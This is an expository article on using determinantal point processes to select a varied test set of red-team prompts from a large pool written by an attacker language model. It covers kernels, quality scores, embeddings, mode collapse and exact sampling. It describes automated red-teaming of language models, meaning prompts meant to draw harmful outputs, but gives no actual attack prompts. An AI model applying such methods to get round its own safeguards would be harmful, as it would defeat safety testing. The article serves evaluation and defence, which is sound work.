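# Selecting diverse red-team prompts with determinantal point processes, and the problem of a collapsed generator

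## Choosing a varied test set from many generated prompts

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before anyone else does. When the system is a language model, the attack is usually a prompt that tries to draw out an answer the model ought not to give. Experts used to write these prompts by hand, which *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes as labour-intensive and error-prone. A language model can now write thousands of them, and somebody then has to choose which to use. One tool for choosing is a determinantal point process (DPP), a probability distribution over subsets of a collection under which similar items seldom appear together. A subset drawn from it therefore tends to be varied.

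In automated red-teaming, a generator (called the attacker in some papers) writes prompts and a target model answers them. A judge, usually a classifier, labels each answer as a failure or not. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that produce a failure. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) defines the goal as finding a diverse set of prompts that lead the target model to harmful outputs. Diversity matters because a hundred successful prompts can all expose the same weakness.

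The pools of generated prompts are large. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used modest hardware to train a generator that wrote 36,864 prompts in each of three runs. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs.

### Ten thousand prompts and a budget of one hundred

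Suppose a generator has written 10,000 prompts (the candidate pool) and the budget covers careful testing of 100. The budget may also allow one pass of the judge over the whole pool. Careful testing takes more work because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so measuring how often a prompt succeeds requires repeated runs. Judges also make mistakes, so people have to read some of the answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on low-validity measurements or on comparisons between unlike things. This is a reason to test fewer prompts more carefully.

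There are more than 10^241 ways to choose 100 prompts from 10,000. Keeping the 100 prompts with the highest judge scores is the obvious method, but it can select many near-duplicates, because light paraphrases of a high-scoring prompt will probably score well too. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), which compares methods for shrinking benchmarks, describes score-based selection as having "no coupling between selected items", meaning that the first choice doesn't affect the second.

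Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, provides some direct evidence that successful prompts cluster together. Using records from the three earlier runs, Tava compared the successful prompts with all valid prompts at each of 72 training updates, and the successful ones were closer together every time. Averaged over the first three or last three updates of a run, their spread was between 73% and 92% of the spread of the whole set. Because the comparisons come from only three runs, with one judge and one measure of distance, they are much weaker evidence than 72 independent comparisons would be.

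Random selection ignores the scores, but it reproduces the proportions of the pool, so a lopsided pool gives a lopsided test set. Late in another of the runs that Tava studied, between 83% and 88% of the valid prompts began with the same four words. A hundred prompts drawn at random from that output would include about 85 with that opening. Random selection can also miss rare ideas entirely. If 50 of the 10,000 prompts test some unusual weakness, a random hundred will miss all 50 about 60% of the time.

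(Random selection is the right method for estimating the generator's overall attack success rate, since that estimate depends on the pool's proportions. It is a poor method for finding as many different failures as possible with 100 tests.)

What both shortcuts lack is any comparison between the prompts already in the set and the next one to go in.

### Similarity as an angle

An embedding model converts each prompt into a vector so that a program can compare prompts numerically. A vector is a list of numbers that can be treated as a point or an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and the model places prompts with similar content near one another. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, written s below, which is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. If every arrow has length 1, s equals the dot product of the two arrows. Two arrows in the same direction have s = 1, and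 two at right angles have s = 0. Cosine distance is 1 − s. In the first of the two studies, Tava counted two prompts as near-duplicates when their similarity exceeded 0.95.

The embedding model determines which prompts count as similar. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) distinguishes variation in meaning from variation in surface form and in style, and notes that different embedding models capture different kinds. If an embedding model doesn't capture the difference between two prompts, a selector that uses its embeddings can't distinguish them.

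### The determinant as a squared volume

Put the similarities of all N prompts into an N by N matrix L, called the kernel, so that the entry L_ij is the similarity of prompts i and j and every diagonal entry is 1. (A full kernel usually includes a quality score for each prompt as well.) For any subset Y of the pool, keep only the rows and columns that belong to Y and call the smaller matrix L_Y. A DPP then assigns Y the probability

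P(Y) = det(L_Y) / det(L + I),

where det is the determinant, a single number computed from a square matrix, and I is the identity matrix. The denominator is the same for every subset and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

An ordinary DPP produces sets of varying size, which is inconvenient for anyone who needs a fixed number of items. Kulesza and Taskar (2011), in *k-DPPs*, noted this problem for search engines, which often show a fixed number of results, and introduced the k-DPP, which considers only subsets of exactly k items. The probability of choosing a subset Y of size k is det(L_Y) divided by the sum of the determinants of all subsets of that size. For the red-teamer, k is 100.

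For two prompts with similarity s, L_Y has 1s on its diagonal and s in the other two entries, so its determinant is 1 × 1 − s × s, or 1 − s². Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, interpret this determinant as the squared area of the parallelogram formed by the prompts' two unit arrows when drawn from a common point. The area is the sine of the angle between the arrows, and s is the cosine of that angle, so the squared area is 1 − s². The parallelogram is a square when the arrows are at right angles and flattens as the angle between them shrinks.

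| Similarity s | Angle | Determinant 1 − s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.0975 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.0199 |
| 1 | 0° | 0 |

The penalty is mild for moderate similarity and severe for near-copies. If only two prompts were being chosen, a given pair with similarity 0.99 would be about fifty times less likely to be chosen than a given pair at right angles. But real prompts on related subjects are rarely close to right angles. For the untrained generator in the second study, Tava reports distances that correspond to an average similarity of about 0.79 between prompts written for the same harmful behaviour and 0.77 between prompts written for different ones. A pair with either similarity has a determinant near 0.4.

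For three prompts the parallelogram becomes a slanted box, and the determinant is its squared volume:

1 + 2 s₁₂ s₁₃ s₂₃ − s₁₂² − s₁₃² − s₂₃².

Three unrelated prompts have a determinant of 1. Two near-copies with a similarity of 0.95 plus one unrelated prompt have a determinant of 0.0975, the same as the near-copies alone, because the third arrow adds a full unit of height. Three near-copies, each with a similarity of 0.95 to the others, have a determinant of 0.00725. The same rule holds in higher dimensions, where ten prompts that all have a similarity of 0.95 to one another have a determinant of about 2 × 10^−11. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* gives a programming example in which embeddings of three versions of quicksort point in nearly the same direction and span almost no volume, while embeddings of three different sorting algorithms span a lot.

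A determinant also detects redundancy that comparing prompts in pairs can miss. Suppose two prompts are at right angles and a third is exactly halfway between them. The third has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the others, which looks tolerable, and each of those pairs has a determinant of 0.5, so a rule that checked only pairs would accept it. But the three arrows lie in one plane, so the box they form has no volume and the determinant of all three is zero. In the embedding, the third prompt is a blend of the other two and adds no new direction.

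### Repulsion without a minimum distance

The tendency of similar items to exclude one another has an exact form. Every ordinary DPP has a second matrix, the marginal kernel K, which comes from L by the formula K = (L + I)⁻¹L. Its diagonal entry K_ii is the inclusion probability of prompt i, the chance that i ends up in the selected set. For a pair,

P(i and j) = K_ii K_jj − K_ij².

If the DPP selected i and j independently, the probability of selecting both would equal the first term. The second term subtracts a square, so it can never raise that probability. As Kulesza and Taskar note, a DPP can't represent items that attract one another.

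A pool of two prompts with s = 0.9 is small enough to work through. The subsets are the empty set, each prompt alone, and the pair, with determinants 1, 1, 1 and 0.19, which sum to 3.19. Each prompt's inclusion probability is 1.19/3.19, about 37%. Independent selection at that rate would take both prompts 14% of the time, but the DPP takes both only 6% of the time. Put another way, once the first prompt is in, the second prompt's chance drops from 37% to 16%. (Fixing the set size, as a k-DPP does, changes these numbers and the formula behind them, but the correlation between two prompts still never becomes positive.)

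A DPP makes near-copies unlikely to appear together but forbids only exact copies, whose determinant is zero. In *Quantifying repulsiveness of determinantal point processes*, Biscio and Lavancier (2014) found that no DPP for points scattered evenly through continuous space can enforce a minimum distance between them, though some rival models can. The same is true of a finite pool, because any two prompts with s below 1 have a positive determinant and so can be selected together. A pool of 10,000 also contains about 50 million pairs, and if a large share of them are near-copies, some will be selected because there are so many. A team that needs a firm rule, such as no two selected prompts with s above 0.95, has to impose it separately.

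The language of repulsion comes from physics. *The coincidence approach to stochastic point processes* (Macchi, 1975) introduced the "fermion" process, named after the particles that cannot share a quantum state. *Determinantal Processes and Independence* (Hough, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2006) connects that exclusion to the fact that a determinant with a repeated row is zero. Starting in 2010, Kulesza and Taskar brought the idea into machine learning, using it first to separate overlapping human figures in images and then for document summaries and image search.

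One of those early uses is close to the red-teamer's problem. The survey *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) describes a weak detector of human poses whose highest scores fall on large clusters of almost identical poses. Filtering its output through a DPP gives a clean set of separate figures. A DPP could similarly select varied prompts from a pool scored by a judge. However, the detector had already found all the people in the image, along with many duplicates, while a pool of generated prompts may not contain every kind of prompt the red-teamer needs.

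### When the pool itself repeats

A mode here is a group of prompts that are variants of one underlying test idea. Language models readily produce modes. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* notes that pressing a model's regenerate button ten times gives ten distinct texts that often express the same idea, because the model writes each one independently and nothing discourages similarity. Mode collapse is the extreme case, in which nearly all of a generator's output falls into a few modes. Zhao and colleagues say that straightforward optimisation for successful attacks often causes mode collapse, and Wallace and colleagues list it among the things a strong generator should avoid.

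Collapse matters when selecting prompts because two pools can look alike but call for opposite responses. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 prompts are variants of one idea and the other 100 are all different. A random sample of 100 would contain about one of the different prompts. A good selector could find far more of them, since they are rare but present in the pool. Now suppose all 10,000 are variants of the one idea. A k-DPP with k = 100 will still return 100 prompts, provided at least one set of that size has a determinant above zero. The determinants may all be tiny, but the k-DPP divides each by their sum, so the resulting probabilities don't show how small they were.

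A selector cannot supply variety that the pool lacks, because every selected prompt comes from the pool. It is harder to determine how much of the scarce variety in a lopsided pool a DPP recovers, and how to tell from 100 selected prompts that the pool had little variety. Practitioners need to know both.

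## Building the kernel from similarity and quality

A full kernel combines the similarities between prompts with a quality score for each one. Building it takes five steps:

1. Embed each prompt as a vector.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
3. Take the dot product of every pair of vectors. The results form the N by N similarity matrix S.
4. Give each prompt i a quality score q_i, a number of zero or more, such as its estimated success rate.
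5. Set L_ij = q_i S_ij q_j.

Kulesza and Taskar use this decomposition because it lets them model quality and similarity separately and then combine them. In the picture of arrows, S fixes the angles and q_i sets the length of arrow i. Since q_i multiplies both row i and column i of the matrix, it enters every determinant squared:

det(L_Y) = (product of q_i² over the prompts in Y) × det(S_Y).

Skipping step 2 makes the length of an embedding act as an unintended quality score. One of the kernels that *Coresets Before Score Sets* compares has this problem because it uses raw dot products. A vector 1.5 times as long as the others gives its prompt 2.25 times the weight.

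### Three prompts and two places

Suppose the pool holds three prompts and we can select only two. Prompts 1 and 2 are paraphrases with S₁₂ = 0.95, and prompt 3 is about something else, with S₁₃ = S₂₃ = 0.2. A uniformly random choice would select each of the three possible pairs a third of the time. The table shows what a k-DPP with k = 2 does, first with equal quality scores and then with q = (3, 3, 1), where the judge rates the paraphrases three times as highly as prompt 3. In the second case, L has 9, 9 and 1 on its diagonal, 8.55 in the entries for the pair of paraphrases, and 0.6 in the other off-diagonal entries.

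| Pair | Determinant, equal quality | Probability | Determinant, q = (3, 3, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.0975 | 4.8% | 7.90 | 31.4% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.96 | 47.6% | 8.64 | 34.3% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.96 | 47.6% | 8.64 | 34.3% |

Giving the paraphrases a threefold advantage in quality almost cancels the repulsion between them. Their determinant grows by a factor of 3² × 3² = 81, while each mixed pair's grows by a factor of only 9. At a quality ratio of about 3.1, the paraphrases would be as likely to appear together as under random selection.

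Some papers build the kernel so that each item's quality multiplies the determinant once instead of twice. *E²DT* (2026), which selects training experience for robots, uses Q^½ S Q^½ + λI, where Q is a diagonal matrix of quality scores. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* likewise multiplies each embedding by the square root of its quality. Under this convention, without the λI term, the scores (3, 3, 1) give the paraphrases 13.2% instead of 31.4%, so anyone who copies a setting from a paper has to check which convention the paper uses.

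The λI term adds a constant to the diagonal, which keeps determinants away from zero but weakens the repulsion. With equal quality and λ = 0.1, the paraphrases' probability rises from 4.8% to 11.6%. Even a set of exact copies then has a positive determinant, so the DPP can select them together.

### Which similarity matrices are valid

A probability can't be negative, so no subset may have a negative determinant. The kernel meets this condition if it is positive semidefinite, which means that the sum of c_i c_j L_ij over all i and j is at least zero for any numbers c₁, …, c_N. A matrix of dot products is always positive semidefinite, because that sum is the squared length of a weighted sum of the vectors. Quality scores only change the lengths of the vectors, so the kernel is still a matrix of dot products.

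Cosine similarity is therefore a valid kernel. The Gaussian, exponential and Matérn kernels, which turn the distance between two embeddings into a similarity, are also valid. Adding valid kernels, or multiplying them entry by entry, gives another valid kernel.

Similarity scores from other sources don't have this guarantee. Suppose a team asks a language model to rate how alike three prompts are, and it rates A and B at 0.95, B and C at 0.95, but A and C at only 0.2. The determinant for each pair is positive, but the determinant for all three is −0.48. No arrows could produce these ratings. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18°, so A and C can be at most 36° apart, and their similarity must be at least 0.805. Kulesza and Taskar describe this property as a kind of transitivity.

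Setting small similarities to zero can also make a valid matrix invalid. Similarities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 among three prompts form a valid matrix with a determinant of 0.014, but setting everything below 0.5 to zero lowers the determinant to −0.28. The usual repair is to replace the matrix's negative eigenvalues with zero, which alters the similarities somewhat.

A plain inner-product kernel on embeddings with d dimensions has rank at most d. Any d + 1 of these embeddings are linearly dependent, so their determinant is zero and a sample can't contain more than d prompts. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions or more, enough for a set of 100, but a team that compresses them to 50 dimensions can't draw 100 prompts. A Gaussian kernel doesn't have this limit as long as all the embeddings differ.

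### The width of a Gaussian kernel

The Gaussian similarity of two embeddings x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where σ is the width. For vectors of length 1 the squared distance is 2(1 − s), so the formula becomes exp(−(1 − s)/σ²). On normalised embeddings, then, a Gaussian kernel ranks pairs exactly as cosine similarity does and only changes the scale. But the scale matters a good deal. For the three prompts with equal quality:

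| Kernel | Probability of the two paraphrases |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 33.3% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 31.5% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 14.2% |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 5.6% |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 3.6% |
| Gaussian, σ very large | 3.0% |
| Cosine | 4.8% |

With a narrow kernel, even paraphrases count as unrelated, and the k-DPP selects prompts at random. Widening the kernel strengthens the repulsion, but only up to a limit. *Determinantal Point Processes in the Flat Limit* (Barthelmé, Tremblay and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a spread-out set of three points is 5.4 times as likely as a clumped set at one width and about 100 times as likely as the width grows without bound. All the determinants shrink towards zero as the kernel widens, but their ratios settle at fixed values.

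Barthelmé and colleagues conclude that a team can sample from the wide-kernel limit itself, without choosing a width. The smoothness of the kernel function matters more there. In another of their examples, which selects six points out of seven, the Gaussian kernel in the wide limit gives one spread-out set a probability of zero, while the exponential kernel strongly favours it. They tentatively suggest that smoother kernels repel over longer distances and rougher ones mostly locally.

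Cosine similarity is the easier default for choosing 100 prompts because it has no width parameter to set. A Gaussian kernel is worth using when the embeddings have too few dimensions for cosine similarity to select 100 prompts, or when the team has some evidence about how different two prompts must be to count as separate tests.

### Embeddings that all point the same way

The embeddings of real prompts on related subjects often point in similar directions. In the first of Tava's studies, the prompts that the untrained generator wrote for one harmful behaviour had an average similarity of about 0.77. A common response is to centre the embeddings by subtracting the pool's average vector from each one, so that only the differences remain. *Coresets Before Score Sets* includes a kernel built from dot products of centred embeddings.

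Centring the embeddings can weaken the repulsion between similar prompts. In an idealised pool where all embeddings share one component, a typical pair might have a similarity of 0.77 and a near-copy pair 0.95. If only two prompts are chosen, a given typical pair is 4.2 times as likely as a given near-copy pair. After centring and rescaling to length 1, the similarities become 0 and 0.78, and the ratio drops to 2.6. To increase repulsion when selecting sentences for summaries, Kulesza and Taskar added a constant feature to every vector, which made all the sentences more alike.

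Centring hardly matters for large sets. A set of 100 typical prompts is about 2.6 times as likely as an otherwise identical set with one near-copy pair. This ratio is about the same with or without centring, because the shared component is only one direction among a hundred.

Centring's effect on the lengths of the vectors matters more. Without rescaling, a prompt near the pool's average ends up with a short vector and a low chance of selection, while a prompt far from the average gets a high chance, even if it is gibberish. Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes that effect but creates a worse one in a lopsided pool. If 9,900 of 10,000 prompts are variants of one idea, the average vector sits almost in the middle of that cluster. Subtracting it leaves each variant with only its small individual deviation, and stretching those deviations to length 1 can make near-copies look unrelated.

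The popular rule of thumb of setting a Gaussian kernel's width to the median distance in the pool fails for the same reason. In that pool, 98% of pairs consist of two variants, so the median is the distance between near-copies. The team can avoid both problems by computing the average and the width from a separate set of prompts that it knows to be varied.

### What to embed

Embedding the prompt's text is the usual choice and takes the least compute, because it requires no answers from the target model. But the embedding can reflect a prompt's presentation more than its subject.

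Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, tested this directly. They assembled sets of prompts that used one template for many harmful topics, and other sets that used many templates for one topic. They then measured diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity to a prompt's nearest neighbours, using an ordinary sentence-embedding model on the prompts and three safety guards on the prompts together with the target's answers. (A safety guard is a model trained to classify harmful content.)

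| Embedding | One template, many topics | Many templates, one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence embedding of the prompt | 0.21–0.27 | 0.26–0.50 |
| LLaMA-Guard, prompt and answer | 0.11–0.15 | 0.03–0.05 |
| DuoGuard, prompt and answer | 0.11–0.15 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Qwen3Guard, prompt and answer | 0.12–0.26 | 0.14–0.19 |

The single-topic sets mostly score as more diverse under the sentence embedding. LLaMA-Guard cleanly reverses this order, but the ranges for the other two guards overlap. Including the answer and using a safety model therefore doesn't guarantee that the embedding measures topics, and a team should run a small test like this on its own embedding model before trusting it.

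Embedding the answer has its own drawbacks. The target has to answer every prompt in the pool, and its answers vary from run to run. Refusals also tend to resemble one another, so refused prompts on different subjects can have similar embeddings. This helps if the test set should contain at most a few refused prompts, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to retest refused prompts across many subjects.

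A team can also remove the part of the embedding that it doesn't care about. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a generator to vary its style while its goals stayed fixed. They projected the subspace spanned by the goal embeddings out of each prompt's embedding and measured similarity on what remained. Two of their training methods had the same overall diversity of 0.20, but the one that rewarded style diversity directly scored 0.62 on style diversity and the other scored 0.50, with a good deal of variation between training runs. Dot products of projected vectors still form a valid kernel, so a team can use the same projection when selecting prompts. To remove style and keep the goals, it would need a set of examples that span the styles.

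*PersonaTeaming* (2025) instead finds the nearest unsuccessful prompt to each successful one and uses the difference between their embeddings. This difference is meant to capture the smallest change that turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. It is closer to what a red-teamer wants to vary, but it can be computed only for successful prompts. When the nearest unsuccessful prompt is far away, the difference also includes much that had nothing to do with the success.

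### Varied wording, few kinds of failure

The kernel defines what counts as diverse, and a sample can be diverse by that definition but expose very few kinds of failure. Suppose prompts 1 and 2 from the example share a template but ask for different harmful things, while prompt 3 asks for the same thing as prompt 1 in different words. The pair of 1 and 3 tests the same failure twice. The k-DPP still selects that pair 47.6% of the time when its kernel is based on prompt text.

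*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* argues that this happens in practice, and that diversity in embeddings doesn't necessarily lead to diversity in attack style or risk category. Attack style is the manner in which a prompt makes its request, and risk category is the kind of harm in the answer. With 11 styles and 14 categories there are 154 combinations. The researchers counted how many of them each training method reached on three target models:

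| Training method | Share of combinations reached |
|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 58–68% |
| Diversity measured by embeddings | 74–80% |
| Diversity measured by style and category | 96–98% |

Embedding diversity is clearly better than none, but it left between 31 and 40 of the 154 combinations empty. The comparison with the third method isn't clean, because that method also trained four generators instead of one and stored its training examples separately for each combination. It was also trained to cover these labels, so it isn't surprising that it did best on them. However, it kept its lead on a combined score of harmfulness and coverage when the researchers relabeled the styles with a judge model that had played no part in training. These results are about training generators, so they are only indirect evidence about selecting from a finished pool. In both cases, though, distance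 between embeddings is a poor stand-in for a difference in style or category.

The direct remedy is to build the kernel from labels. If two prompts have a similarity of 1 when they share a label and 0 otherwise, the DPP will never select two prompts with the same label. *ASPIRE* (2026), which red-teams AI agents, labels each confirmed failure by its consequence, the method of attack, and where in the agent's environment the attack was placed. Any of these could serve as the label in the kernel.

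A kernel built only from labels is crude, however, because it can't distinguish two prompts with the same label. Its rank also can't exceed the number of labels, so 14 risk categories allow a selection of at most 14 prompts. The 154 combinations of style and category would allow 100 prompts if at least 100 of them occur in the pool.

The quality of labels also depends on how they are assigned. Tava gave each prompt the strategy label whose short description, out of seven, was nearest in embedding space, and cautions that labels from the same encoder as the diversity measure are not independent evidence. A kernel built from such labels would miss the same differences between prompts that the embedding misses. Tava also notes that paraphrases can follow one template and still fall below the 0.95 cutoff for near-duplicates, so a low near-duplicate count doesn't show that the templates differ.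 Embedding distance also varies with prompt length.

### Combining several kernels

The sum of valid kernels is also valid, so a team can average a text-based similarity with a label-based one. If prompts 1 and 3 test the same failure and the two measures have equal weight, the similarities become 0.475 for prompts 1 and 2, 0.6 for 1 and 3, and 0.1 for 2 and 3. With equal quality, the probability of selecting the redundant pair, 1 and 3, falls from 47.6% to 26.6%. The pair 2 and 3, which differs in both wording and failure, becomes the most likely at 41.2%.

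When the two similarity measures are averaged, two prompts count as near-copies only if they match on both, so prompts that expose the same failure still count as partly different if their wording differs greatly. If the selection must cover the failure types, it is safer to fix the number of prompts for each type and run a separate k-DPP within each.

The weights can be learned from human judgements. For image search, Kulesza and Taskar showed annotators five pictures and asked which of two others was less similar to them. They used the answers to learn a weighted mixture of 55 k-DPPs, each with its own kernel. For pictures of cars, agreement with the annotators rose from 58.0% with the best single kernel to 64.6% with the mixture. The gains were smaller for cities (56.3% to 61.3%) and dogs (57.7% to 59.8%). Guessing would score 50%, so even the best result left much of the annotators' judgement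 unexplained. Unlike averaging the kernels, using a mixture amounts to picking one kernel at random for each sample, so any one sample is diverse by only one of the measures.

In *Learning the Parameters of Determinantal Point Process Kernels*, Affandi, Fox and colleagues (2014) combined several features in one Gaussian kernel and gave each its own width. They inferred the widths from the same kind of human choices and found that which features mattered depended on the subject. For pictures of cars and dogs, colour mattered more in the annotators' choices than in Google's top results. For pictures of cities, local visual detail did. Red-teamers could collect similar judgements by asking experts which of two prompts adds less to a partial test set. A few hundred answers per category were enough for the image studies, but weights learned for one kind of harm may not suit another.

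### Choosing and tempering the quality scores

The simplest quality score is the judge's verdict, 1 for a failure of the target and 0 otherwise. But a prompt with q = 0 can never enter the sample, so one mistaken 0 excludes it permanently. A minimum score avoids this, but scores enter the determinant squared, so a floor of 0.1 gives a prompt only a hundredth of the weight of one with a score of 1. An estimated success rate, or the judge's stated probability of failure, uses more of the available information than a binary verdict.

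How strongly quality should count is a separate decision. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* controls it with a temperature T, where a low T favours quality and a high T favours diversity. One way to apply the idea here is to replace each q_i with q_i^(1/T). For q = (3, 3, 1):

| Temperature T | Weights after squaring | Probability of the two paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81, 81, 1 | 80.4% |
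| 1 | 9, 9, 1 | 31.4% |
| 2 | 3, 3, 1 | 13.2% |
| Very high | 1, 1, 1 | 4.8% |

At T = 0.5 the DPP is more likely than random selection to pick both paraphrases. The table gives a practical way to set the temperature, which is to take a typical pair of paraphrases from the pool, measure how far their scores exceed those of an average prompt, and raise T until the DPP is clearly less likely than random selection to pick both. Successful prompts tend to cluster, so a strong weight on success pulls the sample towards the clusters, and more so in a collapsed pool.

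Noise in the scores is another reason to temper them. Suppose all three prompts really succeed half the time, and the team runs each one four times. Each prompt has a one in four chance of succeeding exactly three times, and the same chance of succeeding exactly once. If the two paraphrases each succeed three times and the third prompt succeeds once, the estimated scores are in the ratio 3:3:1, and chance alone has raised the probability of selecting both paraphrases from 4.8% to 31.4%. Adding one success and one failure to every count before dividing, a standard correction for small samples, changes the ratio to 2:2:1 and lowers the probability to 16.9%.

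More runs reduce this kind of error, but they don't correct a judge that is consistently wrong. A judge that misreads one answer will probably misread the answers to paraphrases of the same prompt, which raises the scores of a whole group of near-copies. To evaluate their method, Ding and colleagues took a vote among five judges: two general language models, two safety classifiers and a moderation service. Voting reduces the errors that judges make independently, but not the ones they share.

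The kernel can also take a judge's reliability into account. *Reliability-Aware Determinantal Point Processes for Robust Informative Data Selection* (Sarlak and Razi, 2026) studies data sources that sometimes fail to deliver. They showed that the obvious objective, the expected logarithm of the determinant, is minus infinity if any selected item might go missing. A small correction makes it finite and splits it into the usual diversity term plus a reliability term for each item. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, each reliability term works exactly like a quality score.

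For red teaming this is only an analogy, because a missing item is not the same as a misjudged one. Still, it suggests lowering q for prompts on which the judges disagree. That suits a team that wants a set of dependable failures, for instance to check whether a fix has worked. A team that wants to learn something new from its 100 careful tests might raise q for them instead, because a quick first pass has failed to settle those prompts.

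## Drawing the sample exactly, and what exactness guarantees

To draw a k-DPP sample straight from the definition, a program would have to compute a determinant for each of the more than 10^241 possible sets of 100 prompts. Hough and colleagues described an algorithm that avoids this by working with the kernel's eigenvectors. It is still exact, meaning that it draws each subset with the probability the kernel defines. Kulesza and Taskar adapted it to a fixed set size, and their version is still in use. *Data Curation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials by Determinantal Point Processes* (2026), which selects training data for models of the forces between atoms, reproduces it.

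### Eigenvectors first, then prompts

An eigenvector of L is a vector that L multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue, λ. An N by N kernel has N perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1, and none of its eigenvalues is negative. Each eigenvector has one coordinate per prompt, and the squares of these coordinates add up to 1, so each square is that prompt's share of the eigenvector. Large eigenvalues usually correspond to content common to many prompts, and very small ones to fine differences between near-copies.

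The algorithm for an ordinary DPP has four steps:

1. Go through the eigenvectors and keep number n with probability λ_n/(1 + λ_n), independently of the others.
2. Add up each prompt's shares of the kept eigenvectors, and pick one prompt with probability proportional to its total.
3. Project out the picked prompt. This replaces the kept vectors with a set that has one vector fewer, in which every vector has a coordinate of zero for that prompt.
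4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vectors are left.

The repulsion comes from step 3. The picked prompt's total falls to zero, and the totals of prompts that resemble it fall too.

The three prompts from the previous section show how this works. Prompts 1 and 2 are paraphrases with a similarity of 0.95, prompt 3 has a similarity of 0.2 to each, and all three have equal quality.

| Eigenvalue | Shares of prompts 1, 2 and 3 | Content | Chance of keeping it |
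|---|---|---|---|
| 2.028 | 46%, 46%, 7% | Mostly what the paraphrases have in common | 67% |
| 0.922 | 4%, 4%, 93% | Mostly prompt 3 | 48% |
| 0.050 | 50%, 50%, 0% | The difference between the paraphrases | 5% |

Suppose the sampler keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues 2.028 and 0.922. Their squared entries sum to 1 for prompt 3 and 0.5 for each paraphrase, so the first pick is prompt 3 half the time and each paraphrase a quarter of the time. If the first pick is prompt 1, the only remaining vector with a zero for prompt 1 has its one nonzero entry at prompt 3, so prompt 3 is certain to come next. The sampler can pick both paraphrases only if it has kept the eigenvector that distinguishes them, which is unlikely because that eigenvector has a small eigenvalue.

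The proof has two parts. Kulesza and Taskar explain that a DPP is a mixture of simpler processes, one for each set of eigenvectors, each weighted by the product of the set's eigenvalues divided by det(L + I). The independent choices in step 1 produce exactly those weights. For the picking stage, Hough and colleagues use the rule that volume is base times height. A prompt's chance of being picked is the squared height it adds to the box formed by earlier picks, divided by the number of vectors left. Multiplying these chances for k picks gives the squared volume divided by k!. The same set can come up in k! orders, so its total probability is the squared volume.

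### The size of an ordinary sample

Each kept eigenvector adds exactly one prompt to the sample, so the expected sample size is the sum of λ_n/(1 + λ_n) over all eigenvectors, or about 1.20 for the three prompts. A draw contains no prompts 16.4% of the time, one 49.1%, two 33.0% and all three 1.5%.

The sampler never keeps an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero, so a sample can't contain more prompts than the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is the rank of L. The limit on compressed embeddings is one case of this rule. Similarly, if a pool of 10,000 prompts has only 80 distinct embeddings, a sample can't contain more than 80 prompts, whatever kernel the team builds from those embeddings.

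The expected sample size depends on the scale of the kernel, which is unrelated to the testing budget. If 10,000 prompts of equal quality were spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, the kernel would have 1,000 eigenvalues of 10 each, and an ordinary DPP would select 909 prompts on average. Dividing the kernel by 90 would lower the average to 100, but only about one draw in 24 would contain exactly 100 prompts.

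### Fixing the size at k

A k-DPP keeps exactly k eigenvectors and then picks prompts in the same way. It chooses a given set of k eigenvectors with probability equal to the product of their eigenvalues divided by e_k. The number e_k, called the kth elementary symmetric polynomial, is the sum of these products over all sets of k eigenvalues. It also equals the sum of the determinants of all sets of k prompts, so it is the normalising constant of the k-DPP. For the three prompts,

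e₂ = 2.028 × 0.922 + 2.028 × 0.050 + 0.922 × 0.050 = 2.0175,

which matches the sum of the three pairs' determinants, 0.0975 + 0.96 + 0.96.

For 100 places and 10,000 prompts, this sum has far too many terms to add up one by one, but a recurrence makes it manageable. Any set of k eigenvalues taken from the first n either leaves out number n or includes it, so

e_k(first n) = e_k(first n − 1) + λ_n × e_{k−1}(first n − 1).

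A program can fill in a table of these values one eigenvalue at a time, in about N × k steps, or a million here. Kulesza and Taskar's first version used a related set of identities and took about N × k² steps.

The sampler then goes through the eigenvectors from last to first and keeps number n with probability

λ_n × e_{k−1}(first n − 1) / e_k(first n),

lowering k by one each time it keeps an eigenvector. In the example, it keeps the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.050 with probability 0.050 × 2.95 / 2.0175, or 7.3%. Otherwise it has to keep both of the others, and the paraphrases can't appear together. In the 7.3% of draws that do include the small eigenvector, the sampler picks both paraphrases about two times in three. Together these give the 4.8% that the determinants gave directly.

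Always keeping the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues would also fix the sample size but would produce a different distribution. The paraphrases would never appear together, and the inclusion probabilities would change.

A k-DPP also removes the problem of choosing a scale for L. Multiplying L by a constant multiplies the determinant of every k-item set by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change (Barthelmé, Amblard and Tremblay, 2018, *Asymptotic Equivalence of Fixed-size and Varying-size Determinantal Point Processes*).

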